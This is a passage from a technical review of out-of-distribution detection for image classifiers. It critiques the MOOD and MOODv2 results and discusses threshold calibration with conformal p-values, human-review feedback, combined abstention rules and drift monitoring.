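| Reconstruction only | 74.5% | 62.2% | 51.1% |
| Reconstruction, then ImageNet-21k labels | 93.1% | 78.2% (68.2%) | 98.5% (98.2%) |
| Reconstruction, then in-distribution labels | 97.0% | 89.6% | 93.7% (92.9%) |
| All three stages | 99.7% | 97.0% | 98.9% |

Reconstruction alone is a poor detector, so the paper's subtitle, "Masked Image Modeling is All You Need", is an overstatement. With ImageNet-30 as the in-distribution set, reconstruction had an AUROC of 28.6% on flowers, meaning it usually scored them as more familiar than the ImageNet-30 images. It did well only on LSUN scenes, with an AUROC of 96.0% when CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution set. That may be weak evidence that it can detect new objects, because a network trained to fill in local detail could be sensitive to the resizing artefacts in the popular version of LSUN.

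Much of the result depends on labels. Adding the labelled ImageNet-21k stage to the other two raises AUROC from 89.6% to 97.0% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-30, that stage accounts for nearly all of the performance, and fine-tuning on the 30 classes adds only 0.4 points. This makes sense because ImageNet-21k probably already includes those classes.

Fort and colleagues found a similar benefit from labels when they fine-tuned two transformers on CIFAR-100 to almost the same accuracy. The one pretrained with labels reached 93.05% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.78% for the one pretrained with DINO, a self-supervised method. They describe both as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) lists DINO's training set as the smaller, 1,000-class ImageNet-1k. Some of the difference may therefore come from the number of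 pretraining images.

The score also matters. For the full pipeline on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues report 97.0% with the Mahalanobis distance, 90.8% with energy and 83.2% with maximum softmax. The softmax figure is doubtful because the softmax results on all the CIFAR test pairs are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for the original softmax baseline, so they probably come from a different network.

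### The comparison with known outliers

Li and colleagues also claim that masked-image MOOD outperforms Fort and colleagues' few-shot detector, which trains on a few known outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, MOOD reached 99.41% without training on any outliers, while the few-shot detector reached 99.29% after training on ten pictures from each CIFAR-100 class.

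A margin of 0.12 points can't support a general claim. The 100 pickup trucks in CIFAR-100's test set make up 1% of the OOD pictures. A detector that treats pickups as trucks could rank them at chance level, which would lose it 0.5 points of AUROC, about four times the margin, even if it ranked everything else perfectly.

The ranking also reverses when the two datasets swap roles. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, masked-image MOOD reached 98.3%, while the few-shot detector reached 98.70% with a single picture per class.

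AUROCs above 99% may not come only from recognizing classes. Fort and colleagues judged by hand whether each of about 3,800 of these pictures belonged to a CIFAR-10 class, and reached an AUROC of about 96%. They gave only yes-or-no answers, which can lower AUROC, but the detectors may also use differences between the collections that a person would ignore.

### Classes the network has already seen

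Calling this a test "without outliers" is also questionable. ImageNet-21k includes tigers and many other things that appear in CIFAR-100, so the network can learn to tell tigers from house cats during the labelled stage. When both methods kept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, Li and colleagues found that SSD+ accepted 48 tiger pictures as cats, while masked-image MOOD accepted two. The improvement is useful, but it doesn't show that the network would detect an animal missing from both training sets.

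In MOODv2, Li and colleagues acknowledge that detection becomes more or less trivial when a network has seen similar samples in training, and that ImageNet-21k probably overlaps with test sets such as CIFAR and Places.

One test in the 2023 paper used less of this help. For detectors trained on a single ImageNet-30 class, Li and colleagues left out the labelled ImageNet-21k stage to keep OOD labels out of training, though the network had still seen the ImageNet-21k pictures. MOOD's average AUROC was 92.0%, compared with 91.6% for CSI, the method that contrasts rotated copies. On single CIFAR-10 classes, where they kept the labelled stage, MOOD's lead was much larger, at 97.8% against 94.3%. The datasets differ, so the missing labels may not fully explain the smaller lead on ImageNet-30.

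Fine-tuning on one class is odd in itself, because every picture has the same label. Li and colleagues use label smoothing, which moves a share $\alpha$ of the target away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $N$ outputs. The correct class gets

$$1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

With a single output, the target is 1 for any $\alpha$ and the softmax probability is always 1, so there is nothing to learn. The network therefore needs unused outputs. With ten outputs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the real class and 0.01 for each unused one. Training then pulls all the familiar pictures towards the same output, which could also draw their features together. On ImageNet-30, this step raised AUROC from 75.2% to 92.0%.

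The classification baseline also trained on ImageNet-21k, so overlap doesn't by itself explain why one kind of pretraining beats another. But it does affect how well the scores predict performance in a particular application. If a photo app mostly receives images of common animals and objects that its classifier doesn't cover, pretraining on such images is an advantage. The same scores may greatly overstate how well a detector would catch a kind of factory defect that nobody has photographed.

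A cleaner experiment would remove the test classes from ImageNet-21k and repeat all the pretraining. Removing only the labels wouldn't be enough, because the model could still learn what the objects look like by reconstructing their images.

### MOODv2

MOODv2 uses the same general approach with newer encoders (the parts of networks that turn pictures into features) and more scores. Li and colleagues compare encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k and no longer fine-tune on every in-distribution set. They use ViM as the final score.

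To avoid overlap, the paper uses four OOD sets that it describes as unnatural: textures, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. This doesn't solve the problem, because iNaturalist's plant photographs are ordinary and ImageNet-21k has many plant classes. ImageNet-O's pictures come from other ImageNet classes, so pretraining on ImageNet-21k may have included the same photographs.

The table shows the lowest and highest average AUROC that each encoder reached across eight scores, with ImageNet as the in-distribution set. BEiT and BEiT v2 learn by reconstruction. ReAct limits unusually large activations before computing the energy score.

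| Pretraining | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 65.85% (energy) | 81.38% (Mahalanobis) |
| MoCo v3 | 65.57% (energy) | 81.28% (Mahalanobis) |
| DINOv2 | 51.83% (softmax) | 67.60% (ReAct) |
| BEiT v2 | 88.83% (softmax) | 95.42% (ViM) |
| BEiT | 89.00% (softmax) | 95.68% (ViM) |

BEiT's best result is 14.30 points higher than the classification-pretrained network's. Its results also vary less, spanning 6.7 points rather than 15.5. Li and colleagues conclude that simple scores can rival complex ones when the features are good enough.

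The narrower spread partly reflects the ceiling at 100%, and choosing a good score still helps with BEiT. Switching from softmax to ViM cuts BEiT's share of wrongly ordered pairs from 11.0% to 4.3%, a 61% reduction. For the classification-pretrained network, switching from energy to Mahalanobis cuts the share from 34.2% to 18.6%, a 46% reduction.

The reported gain of 2.17 points over the 2023 method is also uncertain. MOODv2 reports the same figures for the older method as for BEiT v2 with the Mahalanobis distance. With BEiT itself, switching from Mahalanobis to ViM raises the average by only 1.29 points, from 94.39% to 95.68%.

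With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, MOODv2 reached 99.98% without fine-tuning on it. Every encoder in the comparison reached at least 99.6% with ViM, including the one pretrained only by classification, so this test is probably too easy to distinguish the encoders. The OOD images are much larger than those in CIFAR-10, and the blur from enlarging the CIFAR-10 images could be enough to tell the two apart.

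### The low DINOv2 result

MOODv2's figures for DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised encoder, are hard to reconcile with later work. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 92.18% for DINOv2 on ImageNet-1k with a nearest-neighbour score. The two papers use partly different OOD sets, but their results also disagree on the sets that share a name. The 2025 paper reports 97.65% on iNaturalist and 92.66% on textures, while none of the eight scoring functions in MOODv2 got DINOv2 above 81% on either.

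MOODv2's set-up may be the cause. MOODv2 describes all its encoders as ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* lists DINOv2 as a ViT-B/14 pretrained on a different dataset, LVD-142M. MOODv2 also didn't test nearest neighbours, so the choice of score could account for some of the difference.

*One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) classifies DINOv2's training as a mixture of contrastive learning and masked-image modelling, so DINOv2 is also a poor example of contrastive learning without reconstruction. In that paper's experiments on detecting defects in industrial products, a related task, features from a masked autoencoder gave the worst results. The paper attributes this to the known weakness of masked autoencoders without fine-tuning. This is consistent with the poor results of reconstruction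 alone in the 2023 ablation.

### Independent comparisons of large encoders

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 ImageNet classifiers with many kinds of pretraining. Their method scales each feature vector to length one before estimating the class centres and covariance. As in the nearest-neighbour method, this scaling stops OOD pictures from looking familiar just because their feature vectors are short. On NINCO, whose creators had removed pictures of known classes, scaling cut one network's miss rate from 58.2% to 31.3%.

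Their results suggest that MOODv2 compared reconstruction with an unusually weak classification baseline. The table gives miss rates on three datasets that both papers used, when each detector keeps 95% of familiar pictures. All five networks were trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k.

| Network and score | Reconstruction | Textures | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
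| MOODv2's baseline, Mahalanobis | no | 66.05% | 81.60% | 74.72% |
| DeiT3-B, Mahalanobis | no | 47.0% | 5.5% | 21.4% |
| SwinV2-B, Mahalanobis++ | no | 28.7% | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| BEiT, ViM (MOODv2) | yes | 24.69% | 1.83% | 13.55% |
| ConvNeXt V2-B, Mahalanobis++ | yes | 26.5% | 1.3% | 7.8% |

SwinV2-B, pretrained only with labels, does about as well as MOODv2. The training recipe also matters, even within one kind of pretraining. Müller and Hein tested four versions of ViT-B/16, all trained on ImageNet-21k, and the average miss rates with the plain Mahalanobis distance ranged from 25.7% to 54.2%. A comparison with a single classification-pretrained network is therefore weak evidence about classification pretraining in general.

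ConvNeXt and ConvNeXt V2 allow a closer test of reconstruction. Version 2 adds masked pretraining, although it also changes the architecture. These are the average miss rates over five OOD sets, with Mahalanobis++:

| Network | Without ImageNet-21k | With ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 44.6% | 24.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2-B | 37.5% | 21.0% |

The second version lowers the miss rate by 7.1 points without ImageNet-21k and by 3.3 points with it. Adding ImageNet-21k lowers the miss rate by 20.3 points for the first version and 16.5 points for the second. Reconstruction may well help, but the larger labelled dataset helps much more in this comparison.

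Some of the strongest systems do use reconstruction. A large version of EVA-02, which learns to reconstruct another network's features for hidden patches, had the lowest average miss rate of all 44 networks, at 17.7%. A large ViT pretrained only with labels reached 21.0% with the plain Mahalanobis distance, and the best CLIP model, also fine-tuned on labelled pictures, reached 22.0% with Mahalanobis++. The two best networks on NINCO, ConvNeXt V2-L and EVA-02, both used masked pretraining and had miss rates of 18.4% and 18.6%. These networks differ in size and training data, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of reconstruction.

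Near-OOD pictures remain difficult even for these encoders. ConvNeXt V2-B missed 46.9% of the pictures in SSB-hard, whose classes come from ImageNet-21k, so having seen similar pictures in pretraining doesn't always make detection easy. Fine-tuning on 1,000 classes may blur distinctions the network learned earlier.

CLIP can also work as a detector without fine-tuning. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, this approach had an average AUROC of 90.77%, a little below DINOv2's 92.18%. Its average miss rate was much higher, at 42.74% compared with 28.34%. CLIP needs only the class names, whereas the nearest-neighbour score for DINOv2 needs features from familiar pictures.

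Earlier layers of these encoders can also help detect unfamiliar pictures. In *Representation Trajectories Matters*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) follow a picture's features from layer to layer. At each layer, they subtract the average features of the picture's predicted class. A small network, trained only on familiar pictures, then predicts what remains at the next layer. The total prediction error measures how unusual the picture's path through the layers is.

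The detector adds 0.3 times the difference between this surprise and the value predicted from the final-layer score. If the predicted surprise is 1.2 and the measured surprise is 3.2, the detector adds $0.3 \times (3.2 - 1.2) = 0.6$.

De la Jara and colleagues tested 38 encoders with each of four in-distribution sets. Adding the path score to Mahalanobis++ lowered FPR95 in 131 of 152 cases, by an average of 4.33 points. Adding it to nearest neighbours improved DINOv2 and two CLIP models on all four sets, by an average of 13.01 points. With Mahalanobis++, all 76 CIFAR cases improved, but only 55 of the 76 ImageNet cases did. The remaining weakness was on the hardest near-OOD images.

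## Setting the threshold and combining it with the classifier's own doubt

A familiarity score becomes a detector once someone chooses the threshold $\gamma$ below which the classifier abstains. The usual choice keeps 95% of familiar inputs and needs no OOD data:

1. Set aside familiar inputs that played no part in training the classifier or choosing the score.
2. Compute their scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
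3. Set $\gamma$ to the 5th percentile. With 1,000 held-out inputs, this is the 50th-lowest score.
4. On a second held-out batch, count the share of inputs below $\gamma$, overall and for each class and data source.

Training pictures are unsuitable for the first step because they tend to score higher than new pictures of the same classes. A threshold set on them would be too high and would flag more than 5% of familiar inputs once the detector is in use.

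The last step can reveal problems that don't show up in an overall rate of 5%. Among ten equally common classes, the detector might flag 3% of the inputs in nine classes and 23% in the tenth. A separate threshold for each class can fix this, but it has to be chosen by the predicted class, since the true class is unknown when the classifier is in use. Separate thresholds also need more data. If 1,000 held-out inputs are split evenly among ten classes, each class has 100 inputs, and its threshold depends on about five low scores.

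Data sources can differ in the same way. Suppose 8,000 held-out pictures come from one camera and 2,000 from another, and the detector wrongly flags 2.5% of the first camera's pictures and 15% of the second's. The overall false-flag rate is 5%, but it rises to 8.75% if the second camera later supplies half the pictures.

### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version of this procedure with a mathematical guarantee. The held-out inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ form a calibration set, and the p-value of a new input $x$ is

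$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \le S(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

where # counts the calibration inputs that score no higher than $x$. If 19 of 999 do, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. The classifier abstains when the p-value is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

For a familiar input, the chance of a p-value at or below any level $t$ is at most $t$. This is because the new input and the 999 calibration inputs come from the same source, so the new one is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Only the lowest 50 places give a p-value of 0.05 or less, so the chance of that is at most 5%. This holds for any network and any score, as long as nobody adjusts the score after seeing the calibration set.

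The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that someone might have drawn, but a working system has only one. For a continuous score and a target rate $\alpha$, the actual false-flag rate follows a Beta distribution:

$$\text{false-flag rate} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\; n + 1 - \ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

With a target of 5%, the middle 90% of this distribution runs from about 2.0% to 8.9% for 100 calibration inputs, from 3.9% to 6.2% for 1,000, and from 4.6% to 5.4% for 10,000. Stricter targets need more data. Bates and colleagues point out that with a target of 1%, the actual rate can easily exceed 1.5% even with 1,600 calibration inputs.

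They also adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector flags fewer inputs. For a single fixed threshold, the Beta distribution gives a simpler correction. Setting $\gamma$ to the 41st-lowest of 1,000 scores instead of the 50th keeps the false-flag rate at or below 5% for about nine in ten calibration sets.

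None of this limits the miss rate, because the calculation uses only the scores of familiar inputs. A detector that gives every input a random score would flag 5% of familiar inputs, as intended, but miss 95% of OOD ones. Real detectors can do worse. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, with the threshold set to keep 95% of familiar comments, the maximum-softmax score missed every programming problem, although its AUROC on them was 78.47%. A detector trained on generated outliers missed none of them at the same setting.

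### How many flags are right

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the false-flag rate is 5% and the miss rate is 28%, about the average for multi-level MOOD on CIFAR-10. The detector then correctly flags 72 OOD inputs and wrongly flags 495 in-distribution ones.

| | Flagged | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
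| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| OOD | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Total | 567 | 9,433 | 10,000 |

Only 72 of the 567 flags are right, or about 13%. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-flag rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

If 10% of inputs were OOD instead of 1%, about 62% of the same detector's flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at 1%, the false-flag rate would have to fall to 0.73%, with the detector still catching 72 OOD inputs.

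A system that processes inputs in batches can directly control the share of its flags that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of the $m$ inputs in a batch, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that, with conformal p-values, the expected share of wrong flags is at most $\alpha$, again averaged over calibration sets.

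This control may leave the system with no flags. With 1,000 calibration inputs, no p-value can be smaller than 1/1,001. To flag anything in a batch of 10,000 at $\alpha = 10\%$, the system would need at least 100 inputs that score below the whole calibration set. About ten familiar inputs would score that low by chance, so around 90 of the 100 OOD inputs would also have to. The detector in the example catches only 72, even at a much looser threshold. A larger calibration set allows smaller p-values but doesn't improve the score.

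Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, 94.3% in the example. Selective risk is the error rate on those answers, counting any answer to an OOD input as an error. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 5% of familiar inputs, and the detector happens to flag a fifth of those mistakes. Without abstention, the classifier makes 495 errors on familiar inputs and answers all 100 OOD inputs, for an error rate of 5.95%. With abstention, 396 errors on familiar inputs and 28 answers to OOD inputs remain, for a selective risk of 4.5%. More than nine in ten of the remaining errors are on familiar inputs, so a better OOD detector alone would reduce selective risk only slightly.

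### Updating the threshold from human review

Limiting the miss rate requires OOD inputs, and a system that hands its flagged inputs to people collects some as it runs. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use these reviews to move the threshold. They note that keeping 95% of familiar inputs has led to miss rates of 60% to 96% on the OpenOOD benchmark. (They call the miss rate FPR, while Bates and colleagues use FPR for the false-flag rate.)

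Their method works as follows:

1. Start with a threshold so high that a person reviews every input.
2. Once the threshold has come down, send every input at or below it to a person. Let the classifier answer the others, but send a random share of them for review too.
3. Use the OOD inputs found so far to estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold.
4. Add a safety margin to each estimate, and choose the lowest threshold at which the total is within the target, such as 5%.

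The random reviews in step 2 are necessary because people who review only flagged inputs won't see the OOD inputs the detector missed. If they also review a random tenth of the answered inputs, each OOD input they find there represents about ten. So if they find 80 OOD inputs among the flagged inputs and two in the random sample, they can estimate that the detector missed about 20 out of 100.

As long as the distributions of scores don't change, the miss rate stays within the target with high probability. But if the score separates the groups poorly, meeting the target produces more false flags. Suppose scores for familiar inputs have a mean of 4, scores for OOD inputs have a mean of 0, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. A miss rate of 5% then requires a threshold of 1.64, which flags only 0.9% of familiar inputs. If the OOD mean is 2, the threshold rises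 to 3.64 and flags 36% of familiar inputs.

Rare OOD inputs are a bigger obstacle. The safety margin is

$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{3c}{N}\left[2\log\log\frac{3cN}{2} + \log\frac{2L}{\delta}\right]}$$

where $N$ is the number of OOD inputs, $L$ the number of candidate thresholds and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. The factor $c$ is 1 while people review everything. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin doesn't fall to five percentage points until people have found about 18,000 OOD inputs. If 1% of inputs are OOD, they would have to review about 1.8 million inputs before the classifier could answer any on its own. The formula is cautious, and a system with a weaker guarantee could start much sooner. Vishwakarma and colleagues report that their method can keep the miss rate at or below 5% on synthetic and benchmark data, but their synthetic test had 20% OOD inputs.

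The method handles changes in the OOD inputs by using only recent reviews. A shorter window drops old inputs sooner but contains fewer OOD examples, so the safety margin grows and more inputs go to people.

### One rule for unfamiliar and doubtful inputs

Most remaining errors in the example involve familiar inputs, so it makes sense to abstain on probable mistakes too. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for doing both. The rule uses a penalty of $c_{\text{in}}$ for abstaining on a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ for answering an OOD one, and $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ for misclassifying a familiar one.

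If pictures like $x$ have density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ among familiar inputs and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ among OOD ones, abstaining contributes $c_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ to the expected cost. Answering with the most probable class contributes

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\big[1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)\big] + c_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$$

The classifier should abstain when answering costs more. Dividing both sides by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule:

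$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\big[1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)\big] + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The first term measures the classifier's doubt about the class, and the second measures how unfamiliar the input is. With $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, this is Chow's rule. When the two costs add up to 1, the rule depends only on the second term.

The penalties must also reflect how common OOD inputs are, because each density describes only its own group. In the earlier system, 1% of inputs are OOD. If the penalty is 1 for abstaining on a familiar input, 5 for misclassifying one and 50 for answering an OOD input, multiplying the first two by 0.99 and the third by 0.01 gives 0.99, 4.95 and 0.50. Scaled to add up to 1, these become $c_{\text{in}} = 0.154$, 0.769 for an ordinary error and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.078$. The classifier then abstains when the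 total in the table exceeds 0.154.

| Picture | Doubt about the class | $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear truck | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 | classify |
| Blurred cat or dog | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.39 | abstain |
| House number | 0.02 | 20 | 1.58 | abstain |
| Half-hidden pickup truck | 0.15 | 1 | 0.19 | abstain |

The pickup shows the advantage of adding the terms. If the unfamiliarity term were zero, the classifier would abstain only when its doubt exceeded 0.20. If the doubt term were zero, it would abstain only when the density ratio exceeded about 2. The pickup exceeds neither threshold, so applying them separately would not make the classifier abstain, but the combined rule does.

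A user who finds costs hard to specify can instead set a budget, such as reviewing at most 6% of inputs, and the relative cost of answering an OOD input. The system estimates the probabilities and density ratios once, tries different costs and keeps the lowest-risk setting that stays within the budget.

### Estimating the rule

The two densities are unknown, so Narasimhan and colleagues offer two ways to estimate the rule. The black-box version uses the maximum softmax probability for the first term and an existing OOD score for the second. Ordinary detection depends only on how the OOD score ranks inputs, but this rule also depends on the score's values. Squaring a positive score, for example, leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but changes the total in the rule, which can reverse decisions.

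The other version trains the network on labelled familiar inputs and an unlabelled mixture of familiar and OOD inputs. One output learns the classes, while another learns to separate familiar inputs from the mixture. If a share $\rho$ of the mixture is familiar, the required ratio is

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{1}{1-\rho}\left(\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} - \rho\right)$$

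They estimate $\rho$ from inputs that are certainly familiar, for which the mixture ratio should equal $\rho$. When the mixture is 90% familiar, the correction turns a mixture ratio of 1.2 into 3.0 and 1.1 into 2.0. It multiplies any error in the ratio by ten, so a small mistake in training can change the decision.

The table gives results for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Each figure is the area under the curve of risk on answered inputs against the share of inputs rejected, so lower is better. Answering an OOD input counts three times as much as an ordinary error, and half of the test inputs are OOD. SIRC is an earlier method by Xia and Bouganis that multiplies two such scores instead of adding them. The residual is ViM's measure of how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features.

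| Method | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | LSUN, resized | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.325 | 0.392 | 0.350 |
| SIRC with residual | 0.270 | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0.387 | 0.355 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.312 | 0.305 | 0.260 | 0.204 | 0.259 |
| Black-box, feature length | 0.223 | 0.286 | 0.226 | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Black-box, residual | 0.204 | 0.308 | 0.234 | 0.296 | 0.461 |
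| Trained on a mixture | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.243 | 0.187 | 0.249 |

On every set, the lowest risk comes from one of the three new estimators, but which one depends on the set. The residual version is the best on house numbers and by far the worst on textures. A user who doesn't know what kind of OOD inputs will arrive therefore can't choose the best one in advance.

The results on ImageNet are less consistent. The residual version had the lowest risk on five of eight OOD sets, while the version based on feature length did worse than maximum softmax on all eight. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their rule often does worse than SIRC when both use the same poor density-ratio estimate. Like Chow's rule, theirs is optimal only when the probabilities are exact.

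They also warn that a lower overall risk can hide worse results for small groups of people. Earlier research found that thresholding the largest class probability can widen existing gaps in accuracy between groups. The check by class and data source should therefore cover selective risk as well as the false-flag rate.

### Outlier training and ordinary errors

Outlier Exposure can improve OOD detection without improving the combined decision. Its score can rank a clear truck that resembles the training outliers below an ambiguous animal that doesn't. That order may be right for finding OOD inputs, but it is wrong for finding ordinary mistakes, because the truck's label is almost certainly correct.

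Experiments by Narasimhan and colleagues give some evidence of this conflict. When answering an OOD input counted as much as misclassifying a familiar one, Outlier Exposure did worse than maximum softmax without outlier training on three of the five OOD sets. On house numbers, for example, the risk was 0.287 with Outlier Exposure and 0.261 without it. When answering an OOD input counted nine times as much, Outlier Exposure did better on all five.

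This pattern suggests that outlier training helps less, and can even do harm, as ordinary errors become more important. But the test didn't measure error detection separately. A tenth of the outlier pictures used in training also came from CIFAR-100, and training the network to be unsure about familiar pictures could have caused part of the harm.

Narasimhan and colleagues argue that methods trained on outliers are best at pure OOD detection but often lose this advantage on the combined task. Their figures only partly support the first claim. On house numbers, Outlier Exposure had an AUROC of 69.9%, compared with 89.7% for the black-box estimator based on feature length. A more direct check is to measure, before and after outlier training, how often the score ranks a correctly classified familiar input above a misclassified one. If that rate falls, the system could estimate doubt with the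 original network and use the retrained one only to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### A likelihood ratio for right and wrong answers

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, don't separate familiar from OOD inputs at all. They compare how common inputs like $x$ are among those the classifier gets right, $p_c(x)$, and among those it gets wrong, $p_w(x)$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that the best score is the ratio

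$$S(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

or anything that ranks inputs in the same order. For any share of right answers that the system is willing to reject, thresholding this score lets through the fewest wrong ones.

If every answer to an OOD input counts as wrong, this is equivalent to the rule of Narasimhan and colleagues with a particular choice of costs. It treats giving a house number any label as just as bad as labelling a cat as a dog, so it doesn't suit a system in which one error is much more dangerous than the other.

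To estimate the ratio, Heng and Soh divide the training features into those of correctly and incorrectly classified pictures. One of their scores, Δ-KNN, compares a picture's distances to its nearest neighbours in the two groups. Its simplest form is $\log v - \log u$, where $u$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest correctly classified example and $v$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest misclassified one. They also propose a Mahalanobis version, and combine either score with the gap between the two largest logits.

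The table gives the average area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, in percent. Lower is better. The first column covers ImageNet with altered or restyled pictures of its classes, and the second covers ImageNet with pictures of new classes. The ResNet-50 column also covers ImageNet with altered pictures, but uses fewer test sets.

| Score | CLIP, known classes | CLIP, with new classes | ResNet-50, known classes |
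|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 8.43 | 11.6 | 16.5 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 5.67 | 9.73 | 16.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 9.83 | 13.1 | 36.4 |
| Δ-KNN | 5.89 | 9.09 | 25.3 |
| Δ-KNN plus logit gap | 5.01 | 8.31 | 16.0 |

Comparing right and wrong examples clearly improves on the ordinary nearest-neighbour score, and the combination does best in all three columns. But with CLIP, most of the improvement over maximum softmax comes from the logit gap, which needs no stored features. With the ResNet-50, Δ-KNN alone is far worse than maximum softmax, and adding it to the logit gap barely helps. The gains were also small for a classifier of product reviews, where the best combination reduced the area from 12.2 to 11.9.

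One possible weakness is that the misclassified examples come from the training set. A network that fits this set almost perfectly makes few mistakes on it, and those few may not resemble its mistakes on new pictures. Held-out pictures would be a better source.

The wrong examples also include no OOD inputs. Suppose a clear familiar picture is at distance 1 from the correct examples and 2 from the wrong ones, for a score of 0.69. A likely mistake with distances of 1.5 and 1 scores −0.41. An OOD picture far from both groups, with distances of 10 and 10.5, scores 0.05. A threshold of zero would reject the likely mistake but accept the OOD picture. Heng and Soh got good average results with new classes, but a separate check for large distances would still be sensible.

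### What to record and how drift shows

An abstention is more useful to the person who receives it if the system also records why it happened. The combined rule makes this easy because, unlike the maximum-softmax score, it keeps doubt and unfamiliarity as separate terms. A useful record contains:

- the input, or a link to it, with its time and source;
- the versions of the classifier, the detector and the threshold;
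- the familiarity score, the most probable classes and their probabilities;
- the size of each term in the abstention rule;
- the reviewer's decision, including what an OOD input turned out to show.

The system should keep the same details for a random sample of answered inputs, because misses appear only there.

The abstention rate gives an early sign of drift, a gradual or sudden change in the inputs. In the base-rate example, the system flags 567 of 10,000 inputs. If the inputs are independent, this number has a standard deviation of about 23, so 701 flags would be a clear warning. With only 500 inputs a day, the same proportional increase would be from about 28 flags to 35, which could easily be chance, and confirming drift would take several days of data.

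The flag rate can rise for different reasons. The number of flags reaches 701 if the share of OOD inputs rises from 1% to 3%, but also if a new camera makes familiar pictures look slightly stranger and raises the false-flag rate from 5% to 6.35%. Reviewing the flagged inputs distinguishes the two cases, because about 31% of them are OOD in the first and only 10% in the second. New OOD inputs may call for better training outliers or a new class, while the camera calls for new calibration data.

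Some drift makes the abstention rate fall. Suppose the OOD share rises to 3%, but the OOD inputs are now all of a kind the detector misses 95% of the time. The system then flags only 500 inputs and answers 285 OOD ones, ten times as many as before. Reviewing a random 1% of answered inputs would turn up about three OOD inputs a day instead of one every three or four days.

After the familiar inputs change, the conformal guarantee no longer applies, and the threshold needs a new calibration set. This set should be a random sample of all recent inputs, from which a reviewer who can't see the scores removes the OOD ones. Flagged inputs that reviewers have confirmed as familiar already have labels, but they would make a poor calibration set because they all scored below the old threshold. Their 5th percentile would be far too low, and the detector would flag almost nothing.

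## Comparing the detectors on equal terms

Calibration sets the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags, but the number of OOD inputs it misses depends on which detector the user picks. Published figures are a poor guide to that choice. One AUROC can be higher than another because the detector is better, or because the researchers used a different network, test images or training outliers. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the test sets used by more than 100 recent papers from the main conferences.

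Changing only the network can change a detector's score. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) point out in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* that the later pretrained networks in torchvision, a standard software library, classify ImageNet more accurately than the earlier ones but detect OOD pictures much worse. A paper that used the later networks would therefore tend to report a lower score for the same detector.

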